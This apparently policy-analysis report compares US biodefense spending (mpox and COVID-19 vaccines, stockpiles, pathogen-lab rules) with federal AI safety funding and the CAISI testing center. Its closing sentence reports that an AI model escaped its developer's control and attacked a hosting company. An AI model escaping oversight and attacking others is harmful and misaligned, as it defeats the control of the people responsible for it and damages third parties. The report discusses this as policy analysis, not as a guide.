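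Reuters reported in June 2022 that the government owned more than a million other doses, but the manufacturer still held them (Inquirer News' *US to get 36,000 more monkeypox vaccine doses this week, HHS says* (2022)). The FDA had not inspected one of the plants, so Americans could not receive its doses until late July. *Maintaining Warp Speed* (O'Leary, Barnes-Weise and colleagues, 2023) points out that HHS also had to negotiate contracts for putting vaccine into vials, which it could have done in advance. US cases peaked in early August. On August 9 the FDA allowed injections into the skin, which used one-fifth as much vaccine.

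The vaccine worked well in the people who got it. *Estimated Effectiveness of JYNNEOS Vaccine in Preventing Mpox* (Dalton, Diallo and colleagues, 2023) compared 309 mpox patients with 608 people without mpox from the same high-risk groups. One dose cut the risk by an estimated 75 percent and two doses by 86 percent. Estimates for two doses in other observational studies range from 66 to 89 percent. People who sought vaccination may also have been more careful in other ways, which would inflate these estimates.

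It is harder to say how much the vaccine shortened the outbreak, because men at risk also reduced their number of sexual partners. Two models give very different impressions of the vaccine's effect. *Public Health Impact of the MVA-BN Vaccine During the 2022 Mpox Outbreak*, which modeled Washington, DC, estimated that behavior change alone would have prevented 25 percent of cases in a year, and that vaccination and behavior change together prevented 84 percent. By that estimate, the city would have had almost five times as many cases without the vaccine (75 for every 16). In *A Microsimulation Model of Mpox in Los Angeles County*, starting vaccination eight weeks later increased cases by only 20 percent, while a three-week delay in changing behavior nearly doubled them.

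Applying each result to the whole country gives a rough range, based on the 31,277 US cases and 55 deaths in GAO's *Mpox Response Highlights Need for HHS to Address Recurring Challenges* (2024) and California's hospitalization rate of 4.3 percent.

| Assumption | Extra cases | Extra hospital stays | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine, Washington model | 115,000 | 5,000 | 200 |
| Vaccine eight weeks later, Los Angeles model | 6,300 | 270 | 11 |

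The rows cover different questions, and neither city is typical of the country. The Washington modelers had to use activity on Reddit, a discussion website, to estimate how cautious people were. Still, the results from both cities suggest that the vaccine prevented a lot of painful illness and relatively few deaths. It may have mattered more for keeping mpox from returning once people went back to their usual habits.

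Mpox is the best evidence for buying products against specific agents. No company would have developed a new smallpox vaccine for commercial sale, and mpox had attracted little investment in the decades when it mainly affected Africa. Doctors also tried the smallpox drug tecovirimat against mpox, but it did not speed healing in later trials.

### Early money for COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines that most Americans received use messenger RNA (mRNA). *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) searched federal grants and contracts back to 1985 for money that led directly to these vaccines. All amounts are in 2022 dollars.

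| Period | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–2019 | NIH research and early trials | $116 million |
| 1985–2019 | Defense Department support for mRNA companies | $72 million |
| 1985–2019 | BARDA's contract with Moderna for a Zika vaccine | $148 million |
| 2020–March 2022 | Clinical trials | $2.2 billion |
| 2020–March 2022 | Manufacturing and basic research | $108 million |
| 2020–March 2022 | Buying vaccine, including a billion doses for other countries | $29.2 billion |

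The first three rows add up to $337 million. This is a low estimate, since Lalani and colleagues also found $5.9 billion in NIH grants indirectly connected to the vaccines.

Some of the most important science behind the mRNA vaccines had little to do with biodefense. Canadian researchers led the work on the fat particles that protect the mRNA, and Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to stop mRNA from causing inflammation. Studying why a 1966 vaccine against a common childhood virus had failed helped NIH scientists and their partners learn which shape of the coronavirus's spike protein to copy. Biodefense agencies contributed more to turning these ideas into vaccines for people. Defense Department money supported the German company CureVac before the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, which tested a rabies vaccine in 2013.

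Years of testing mRNA technology against other diseases seem to have helped Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared them with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly.

BARDA could also redirect existing contracts. In February 2020, it shifted its partnership with Moderna from other vaccines to one for COVID-19, and its partnership with Regeneron, which had produced the Ebola antibodies, to COVID-19 antibodies. Both products had emergency authorization within a year. BARDA eventually supported more than 130 COVID-19 partnerships, which led to the authorization or purchase of four vaccines, eight treatments and 29 diagnostic tests (Johnson, White and Disbrow (2022), in *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*). Johnson and Disbrow worked at BARDA, and the count does not show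 which products would have appeared without its support.

### Operation Warp Speed

In spring 2020 the government set up Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of HHS and the Defense Department, to get vaccines into use quickly. It backed several vaccines of different types and supported six large efficacy trials, which used common measures so officials could compare the results. It also paid to expand manufacturing while the trials were still running and signed advance purchase agreements for hundreds of millions of doses. Each candidate had an official who managed it and could release money quickly, and weaker candidates lost their place as others moved ahead.

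Building factories before the trial results can be worth it, even though some of them will be for vaccines that fail. Suppose there are six candidates, each needs a $500 million factory, and waiting for results would delay the vaccine by six months. Building all six at once would cost $3 billion, and $1.5 billion of that would be lost if half the candidates failed, but it would avoid the delay.

Lalani and colleagues cite estimates that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 1.1 million deaths in the US and 20 million worldwide in their first year of use. If the benefit was spread evenly over that year, six months of vaccination prevented about 550,000 US deaths, and the wasted factories would cost less than $3,000 per death prevented. These estimates depend on a model of how the virus would have spread without vaccines, and on how long people would have kept avoiding one another. But even if the true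 benefit was a tenth as large, the cost would be under $30,000 per death prevented, far below the $10 million or more that US agencies will usually pay.

The purchase agreements gave companies a guaranteed market, as BioShield had promised to do on a much smaller scale. Nearly all of the $20.4 billion that the US government paid Pfizer and BioNTech was for doses, while Moderna also received $1.7 billion from BARDA for trials. A trial of Moderna's vaccine with about 30,000 participants found it 94 percent effective. The FDA authorized both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists identified the virus.

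The program also had problems. The Baltimore plant lost most of the vaccine it made. States struggled to give out the first doses, and by mid-January 2021 they had used only 12 million of the 31 million delivered (*Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*). O'Leary and colleagues add that the purchase agreements barely covered later versions of the vaccines, which left the government with less influence over boosters. Once the first vaccines were ready, the program turned to distribution, and work on nasal vaccines, which might block infection better, moved slowly.

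### The missing masks

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, with no vaccine and little treatment, hospitals needed masks, and the stockpile had far too few. Excluding its COVID-19 money, HHS spent nearly $5 billion on countermeasures from fiscal 2015 through 2021, mostly for anthrax and smallpox (HSToday's *GAO*). Kadlec conceded that cheaper anthrax vaccine would have left more money for masks.

Shifting a tenth of the $5 billion to masks would have bought 500 million of them at a hypothetical $1 each. Masks protect against many germs that spread through the air, including ones no one has identified. But they expire too, and a severe pandemic could use up 500 million within weeks, so the country would still have needed factories able to make more.

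### Did general capabilities do better?

COVID-19 suggests that the best investments were in capabilities that suit many threats, such as mRNA technology and experienced partner companies. The Ebola response supports part of this conclusion. Regeneron could make a new antibody during an epidemic because it already had a way of producing antibodies in mice, and BARDA's work with the company on Ebola later helped against COVID-19.

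But the Ebola vaccine and Jynneos were products for particular diseases, and general capabilities have also failed. BARDA designed the three manufacturing centers of 2012 to serve many purposes, but they sat mostly idle and then performed badly in 2020. So the evidence that general capabilities work better comes mainly from COVID-19, though it killed far more Americans than Ebola and mpox combined.

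Successful projects are also easy to identify afterward. At the end of 2019, no mRNA vaccine had been licensed, and an auditor could fairly have said that BARDA's $148 million Zika contract had produced nothing usable. A fair assessment has to count the cost of the other projects against the successes and allow for the chance that no pandemic would have come.

The highest estimate of civilian biodefense spending is $78.8 billion for fiscal 2001–2014. At $10 million per death prevented, the program would have to prevent about 7,900 deaths to be worthwhile. COVID-19 vaccines prevented an average of about 3,000 US deaths a day in their first year, so bringing them forward by three days would have been enough. That calculation assumes a pandemic occurs. If there was a 2 percent chance each year of one on this scale, the chance of at least one in 20 years was about 33 percent. Allowing for those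 odds, the program would have needed to bring vaccines forward by about eight days.

The spending probably helped. Pfizer's vaccine, authorized a week before Moderna's, would likely have arrived at about the same time without BARDA. But the government had ordered 300 million doses from each company by early February 2021, and losing one of the two vaccines would have slowed vaccination by much more than eight days. This doesn't show that the money was well divided. Most of the $78.8 billion had no connection to mRNA, and Congress could have bought the same head start for far less.

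Natural outbreaks also cannot test the largest purchases. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so even a very good vaccine would not have been useful in an epidemic. If the stockpile deterred an attack, there would be no visible evidence of it. BioShield's anthrax purchases through 2013 cost roughly $1.5 billion. At the same $10 million per life, they were worthwhile if they lowered the chance of an attack killing 10,000 people by at least 1.5 percentage points over the decade, either by deterring it or by treating its victims.

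That amount is not implausible, but nobody can check it, and an attacker deterred by the anthrax stockpile might choose another agent. Supporters of almost any purchase could make a similar argument. This argument is a reason not to count the anthrax money as wasted, but a weak reason to spend more.

### Capability instead of a stockpile

O'Leary and colleagues, who drew on a 16-member task force, want the government to move from stockpiles held "just in case" toward countermeasures made "just in time". The government would pay for technologies that developers can adapt to a new germ, that manufacturers can scale up quickly, and that have ordinary uses between emergencies. Contracts signed in advance would require companies to switch production in an emergency, at a price set by an agreed formula. One official would run the program, and independent scientists would review its priorities.

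They would also test these capabilities regularly, by having companies develop a product against a deadline. Before COVID-19, Moderna and NIAID had planned a "stopwatch" drill to see how fast they could produce a vaccine ready for human trials, but the money was not readily available. Regular drills might have exposed the problems at the 2012 manufacturing centers before an emergency.

Johnson, White and Disbrow make the strongest case for keeping stockpiles. A licensed product already in a warehouse can ship within hours, while even the record-breaking COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. They think current technology cannot meet the government's goal of a new vaccine within 100 days. They also warn that the COVID-19 success may not be repeated, since decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced vaccines for HIV or hepatitis C. As BARDA officials, they have an interest in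 defending stockpiles, but these points are correct.

Speed matters most when a disease spreads fast. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every ten days reaches about 260 cases after two weeks and 102,000 after 100 days. A product that takes 100 days would be useless against anthrax, because people who inhale the spores can die within days.

The choice depends on how likely it is that the stockpile covers the next threat. Let *q* be that chance and *s* the share of deaths the stockpiled product would prevent. Let *w* be the chance that a general technology works against the threat, and *d* the share of deaths it would prevent despite arriving later. For the same money, the stockpile is better if

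*qs* > *wd*

Suppose a stockpiled product would prevent 80 percent of deaths if it covers the next threat, and a general technology has a 50 percent chance of working and would then prevent 40 percent. The general technology would prevent 20 percent of deaths on average, so the stockpile is the better choice only if its chance of covering the next threat, *q*, is more than 25 percent. For deliberate attacks, *q* may fall after the purchase, since attackers can switch agents.

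A government can also buy both. In this example, if *q* is 25 percent, either approach alone prevents 20 percent of expected deaths, but the two together prevent 35 percent, because the general technology covers threats the stockpile misses. O'Leary and colleagues accept that products against known threats still matter. Stockpiles make most sense for threats that kill quickly, like anthrax, and for the few contagious diseases that are well understood and very dangerous, like smallpox. The mpox outbreak suggests that HHS could hold a small stock of usable doses for some products, with the filling contracts and inspections completed in advance, instead of tens of millions of doses that expire together.

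General technology also needs steady money, so O'Leary and colleagues ask for ten-year funding. They suggest attaching it to defense bills or charging a small percentage on commercial sales of products that the government helped develop. A sales charge suits mRNA because companies can use it for ordinary vaccines. But political support may be harder to secure than revenue. HHS began winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects in 2025, less than five years after the first mRNA vaccines reached the public. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, 2026) warns that growing scrutiny of NIH's grants in the field could threaten decades of progress.

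## Did the research boom create new risks or displace other science?

NIAID's biodefense budget reached $1.6 billion in fiscal 2004, and only about 30 percent of it went to research project grants, the ordinary awards that let a scientist run a laboratory. NIAID also set up ten regional centers, each a group of universities and related institutions, and signed product contracts such as VaxGen's. It paid for two national laboratories equipped to handle the most dangerous organisms, at Boston University and in Galveston, Texas, and for 13 smaller regional ones. Six of the 13 were operating by 2009, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

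The money also paid for basic science. NIAID-funded researchers studied how bacteria sense chemical signals and move molecules across their membranes, which both harmless and dangerous species do. But some of the scientists the spending was meant to help criticized it, and it led many more laboratories to work on organisms like the one in the anthrax letters.

### The microbiologists' complaint

In March 2005, the journal *Science* published an open letter from more than 750 microbiologists to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University organized the letter. The signers argued that research on a handful of possible weapons was drawing money from more important health problems, such as tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia (UCSF 2005). Another 77 scientists at NIH joined the protest, according to Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

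The signers compared grants awarded in fiscal 1996–2000 with those awarded from fiscal 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for harmless model microbes fell by 41 percent, and grants for other disease-causing microbes by 27 percent.

NIAID replied that the comparison was flawed. It fairly objected that the later period was eight months shorter, but the effect is small, since scaling the later counts up to five years still leaves declines of about 32 and 16 percent. A more serious problem is that the signers looked only at grants reviewed by four panels, while the number of panels reviewing NIAID's grants on how bacteria function had grown from 21 to 30. They also searched grant summaries for words such as "plague," which appears in many summaries of work unrelated to the plague bacterium.

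NIAID's own count of its research project grants is more complete.

| Fiscal year | Biodefense grants | All other grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 95 ($27 million) | 3,242 ($1,324 million) |
| 2003 | 491 ($205 million) | 3,478 ($1,483 million) |
| 2004 | 741 ($477 million) | 3,376 ($1,565 million) |
| 2005 (estimate) | 887 ($484 million) | 3,280 ($1,622 million) |

These figures support NIAID on the main question. Biodefense did not shrink spending on other grants, which rose by more than a fifth in four years. Tuberculosis was a poor example for the signers, because NIAID's spending on it doubled between 2000 and 2004, partly with biodefense money.

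The signers were right that growth had become lopsided. NIAID had 830 more grants in 2005 than in 2001, and 792 of them were for biodefense. The number of other grants fell after 2003, which NIAID blamed on rising costs per grant and a flattening budget. Some of the imbalance came from relabeling existing work as biodefense.

NIAID's figures also don't settle the narrower complaint about basic bacteriology. The "other" column includes research on AIDS, allergies and asthma, which could have grown while work on harmless bacteria shrank. NIAID reported that its grants on how bacteria function had increased overall, but it did not say how many of the new grants were for biodefense organisms.

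Whether biodefense displaced other science also depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. NIAID said the administration would have given it to another agency, in which case microbiologists lost nothing when NIH received it. They lost a good deal of funding if Congress would have spent it on other diseases. NIAID's account seems more likely for 2003, because the money came so soon after the anthrax letters.

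### Who may hold a dangerous pathogen

Until the late 1990s, almost anyone in the United States could legally own plague bacteria. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the change to the case of Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and white supremacist ties. In 1995, Harris used a fake laboratory letterhead to order three vials of plague by mail, which police found unopened in his car. Owning them was legal, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

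Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of listed organisms and toxins, called select agents. The law did not cover laboratories that kept what they already had. When the FBI asked in 2001 which laboratories held anthrax, the CDC could give it only a list that was probably incomplete. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 closed that gap by requiring anyone who possesses a select agent to register.

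A registered laboratory must write plans for security, safety and emergencies, admit inspectors without notice, and report any theft, loss or accidental release. The FBI checks everyone who needs access. The law bars people convicted of serious crimes, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and anyone who has been committed to a mental institution. It also bars citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Since 2012, laboratories holding the 13 most dangerous agents have also needed three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and continuing assessments of their staff.

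Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Only one of 3,412 shipments was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company's facility had destroyed the package. This record is reassuring, but laboratories report only what they notice, and they could miss a theft because a thief needs very little of an organism that can be regrown.

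Regulators had also suspended or revoked about ten laboratory registrations by 2016, when roughly 300 institutions were registered, according to *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for an AI policy institute. That suggests that some laboratories would have behaved worse without the rules, although it doesn't show that the rules stopped an attack. The rules are weakest for organisms that live in soil or animals, because someone with modest training could collect those without access to a registered laboratory.

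### What the rules cost

Many scientists expected the rules to drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act* by counting research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients and is not a select agent.

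Most of the feared harms did not appear. After 2002 there were more papers, more authors and more institutions working together. But researchers published far fewer papers per dollar, according to Morse's summary of the study.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
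| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Even that remainder is hard to blame on the rules, because the funding boom began in the same year. NIAID's spending on biodefense grants rose almost 18-fold between 2001 and 2004. Researchers could not have increased their output that quickly under any rules, since laboratories take years to build and grants take years to produce papers. NIAID also wanted products, and a company that spends $10 million making a vaccine stable in storage may publish very little. Morse adds that the study did not account for the cost of the animal experiments in high-containment laboratories that such products need. Morse is a CDC scientist who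 helped design the original rules and has some interest in defending them, but the objection is sound.

The researchers also found that authors left anthrax and Ebola research more quickly than they left *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The rules should have affected that kind of anthrax research least, so something else may have caused the decline.

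The select agent rules diverted some research money to security. About 40 percent of select agent researchers surveyed in 2004 and 2005 said they had used research money for security upgrades. But in a later survey, 93 percent of respondents agreed that these organisms should be regulated. A comparison with select agents that received little new money would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the research boom.

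### More laboratories, and nobody counting

Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for organisms such as anthrax that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola, and requires workers to shower on leaving and the laboratory to have its own air supply. The United States had five institutions with level 4 laboratories in 2004, and by 2009 it had seven such laboratories and plans for 13. The number of level 3 laboratories grew much faster. The table covers laboratories registered with the CDC to hold select agents.

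| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| People approved for access | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| CDC inspectors, including contractors | 25 | 28 |
| CDC budget for oversight | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

There were about 17 laboratories for each inspector in 2004 and 49 in 2008. But the growth in laboratories probably overstates the growth in risk. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so some of the early increase may reflect late paperwork. Institutions could also count a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. The number of people with access, which matters more for the risk of theft or misuse, rose by only 24 percent.

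Laboratories without select agents did not have to register, even if they worked with other dangerous organisms. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies, and none knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, and none was responsible for finding out. Each agency had built what it thought it needed, and GAO found no estimate of how many laboratories the whole country needed. In Britain, a laboratory needs the regulator's consent or a license before it starts this kind of work.

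An accident at Texas A&M University shows how little regulators could detect. In February 2006, a worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause lasting fever and fatigue, after cleaning a chamber used to spray the bacteria into the air. The worker had neither approval nor training to handle them. CDC inspectors visited 13 days later but did not learn of the infection, because neither the worker nor the university knew about it yet. The diagnosis took about two months. The university then did not report the infection, although the law required it to. The CDC heard about it a year later, only because a watchdog group had obtained the university's records.

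GAO recommended that the president's national security adviser make one body responsible for judging how many laboratories the country needs and their combined risks. GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented after White House staff rejected it in 2012. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that auditors found in July 2014, after safety lapses at CDC laboratories, that still no single body had this responsibility.

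### The insider

The FBI's case against Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher, suggests that biodefense work can itself create danger. The FBI said that Ivins had the skills and equipment to make the powder, that he had worked unexplained late hours around the time of both mailings, and that spores in the letters shared genetic mutations with those in a flask he controlled.

The genetic evidence is weaker than it first appeared. The National Academies reviewed the FBI's science in 2011 and found it consistent with the flask being the source, but not enough on its own to establish where the spores came from. Other staff may have had access to the flask. The Justice Department's case therefore depends heavily on Ivins's behavior.

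The lesson about laboratories would still hold in part if Ivins were innocent. The letters contained the Ames strain, which researchers kept in laboratories, so another culprit would probably have been connected to one.

It is much harder to say how to stop such a person. Scientists cannot count bacteria exactly, and GAO's experts said ordinary counting error could hide the loss of up to 5 percent of a stock. Ivins kept a security clearance and passed a polygraph test about the attacks. In November 2007, the Army both barred him from its high-containment laboratories and certified him under its program for checking staff reliability.

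Screening also has a statistical problem because dangerous insiders appear to be rare. GAO estimated that Ivins, if guilty, was the only such insider among several thousand scientists and technicians over about 60 years. If one of 10,000 workers were dangerous, a test that caught 90 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 100 innocent people. Officials would have to investigate all of them, and some good scientists might leave. A federal advisory board found too little evidence that screening programs work to justify a national one. Limiting the number of people and places that hold these organisms would lower the risk without anyone having to predict behavior, but it would also slow the research.

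### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Some biodefense research gives pathogens new abilities. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams reported altering bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Supporters argue that such work shows health officials which natural strains to watch and lets developers test vaccines early. Critics reply that an accident or theft could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent. Some AI safety work raises a similar problem because it can also make models more capable.

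Much of the disagreement is about the probability that an experiment will start a pandemic, which nobody can measure well. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, a one-in-100,000 chance of starting it means 100 deaths on average, while a one-in-10-million chance means one. A reasonable person could approve the experiment at the lower risk and forbid it at the higher one.

The Select Agent rules only partly address this. They require special approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed organism resistant to drugs, and by late 2021 they had prevented about ten such experiments. But Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that a list of known pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet. When they wrote, separate federal policies covered engineered pathogens only at institutions that received federal money. Canada requires a license for potentially dangerous work on both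 new and listed pathogens, and applicants must assess the risks first. This seems a better design, although experts may still disagree about whether an assessment is right.

### NIAID's change of course in 2026

NIAID began to move away from biodefense in early 2026. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, which summarizes reporting by *Nature*, describes emails telling staff to delete both terms. Staff expected the institute to give less priority to biodefense, pandemic preparedness and HIV. In a January commentary, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and colleagues said NIAID would focus on the infectious diseases that now affect Americans most, and on allergy and immune disorders.

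This is close to what the microbiologists asked for in 2005. There is a strong case for funding research on diseases that kill people every year. But about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget supports work on dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases, and chemical and radiation threats, and companies would have little reason to fund that early research if NIAID stopped.

An agreement made public in September 2026 lets NIH send money to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to develop countermeasures. Edwards (2026), in *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures*, reports that the two sides signed it in early August. Robert Kadlec, who ran the HHS preparedness office until 2021, leads the office that will award the contracts.

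The Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* covers treatments, diagnostic tests and protective equipment but does not list vaccines. NIH transfers the money for each project before the War Department signs a contract. NIH makes the final decision on what civilian products must do, and the War Department makes it for products meant for troops. Either side can withdraw with 180 days' notice.

Representative Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, called the agreement a "secretive attempt to siphon research funds away from NIH," according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*. Bhattacharya answered that NIAID would lead the work and all of it would serve public health. Donovan (2026), a former State Department and White House science official, objects in *Inside the DoW’s Raid on NIH Funds* that the agreement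 allows "effectively unbounded" transfers.

Donovan is right that the agreement sets no ceiling, but NIH must place an order for each transfer, so its leaders can limit the total. The War Department has experience with large development contracts that NIH mostly lacks, but BARDA has it too. Transferring a quarter of NIAID's roughly $2.2 billion for these threats would move about $550 million, more than half of BARDA's development budget for 2026.

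University laboratories may have the most to lose. In 2005, NIAID defended its biodefense budget partly by arguing that another agency, such as the Defense Department, might not have welcomed academic microbiologists. The new agreement allows the War Department to award grants as well as contracts, but it does not reserve any funding for basic research.

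## What does the government spend on AI safety now, and how alike are the two problems?

AI safety research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on detecting and limiting dangerous behavior or misuse. The federal government has no equivalent of BioShield or BARDA for AI safety. Its main AI safety office is a small testing center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in fall 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

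### The center's budget

Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research in fiscal 2026, of which up to $10 million could go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in each of the two previous years. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger center, a $10 million federal loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 brings the yearly total to about $15 million. The institute puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 experts and no computing.

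BioShield's original reserve averaged about $560 million a year over ten years, 56 times the center's 2026 ceiling before adjusting for inflation. That comparison exaggerates the gap because BioShield bought finished products, while the center tests models and writes standards. NIAID's fiscal 2001 biodefense budget of $42 million, which Congress set before the anthrax letters, may be a closer match.

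Proposals for the center's future budget differ widely, partly because they assume centers of different size and scope. IFP estimated the cost of a minimal version and of one able to do everything the administration has assigned to the center. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger center with its own high-security computing facilities. The president's fiscal 2027 request for the center is $27 million according to IFP and $28 million according to a NIST budget presentation. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by 14 percent.

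| Yearly amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The most the center could receive from Congress in fiscal 2026 |
| $20 million | House bill, for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's minimal center |
| $27–28 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped center |
| $67–155 million | Federation of American Scientists' center, plus $155–275 million to set it up |
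| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill, withdrawn in June 2026 |

The House science committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered the $100 million amendment but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Both explanations may be true. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources."

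Even if the bill passes, it would only authorize the $20 million, and Congress could appropriate less. In fiscal 2014, Congress gave BioShield less than half its authorized amount. The center's fiscal 2027 budget is unsettled because a stopgap spending law runs only to December 11, 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

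Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that little may happen until "some scary thing happens," after which Congress might quickly expand the center. Biodefense funding followed that pattern after the anthrax letters.

### Safety money elsewhere

Other agencies also pay for AI safety research, but they combine it with other work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university science, invests more than $700 million a year in AI of all kinds. NSF's *Super Intelligence*, an overview of that work, gives the total but no separate figure for safety. If 2 percent went to safety, that would be $14 million, more than the center's appropriation. The defense research agencies and the Energy Department also fund work on making AI reliable and secure, and their safety spending is just as hard to separate. The federal total is therefore larger than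 $10 million and could be several times larger.

Compiling that total runs into the same labeling problem that blurred the biodefense figures. Most federal AI money pays for using AI or making it more powerful. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, an effort called the Genesis Mission, while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Using AI to find new battery materials may be worth funding, but it doesn't make AI safer.

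Companies probably spend much more than the government, though outsiders can't easily check what they count as safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading developer uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. At that rate, a company with $10 billion a year in computing costs would spend $500 million a year on computing for safety research. Company commitments can be short-lived. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems smarter than people, but it dissolved the team responsible in May 2024.

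Philanthropies were among the first to fund the field. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said in 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on a single call for proposals in technical safety research, four times the center's yearly appropriation.

The British government's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, judging by two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the US center's $15 million and more than three times its staff. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share of government spending. That seems too high, because the federal government spends roughly four times as much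 as the British government, which would put the figure nearer $350 million.

### Who controls the center

The center tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and nobody has to act on its findings. According to Transformer, the center had little influence when the government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, or delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The safety documents the two companies published for those models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the center.

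The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

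Critics fear that the White House will soften or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. The administration has said it would rather work with the companies than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). It announced a voluntary safety accord in September but has not explained how it will check whether companies comply. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

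They may be right about the money, but that doesn't require the center to stop publishing. Much of what outsiders know about VaxGen's vaccine and BioWatch comes from GAO's published audits, which the agencies sometimes disputed. Without similar reports on AI, Congress can't tell whether the center's tests are any good. The center should withhold some details, such as the instructions that led a model to give dangerous help, but it could usually publish the overall result.

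Obernolte's bill would write the center into law, which would make it harder for a future administration to close, but it would not stop a president from choosing a compliant director. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

### What the two problems share

AI officials, like biodefense officials, cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting past ones. Gan, an economist, models two cases, assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe in one and 25 percent in the other if AI development proceeds at full speed. AI officials do have smaller warnings to learn from, while biodefense officials had few. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

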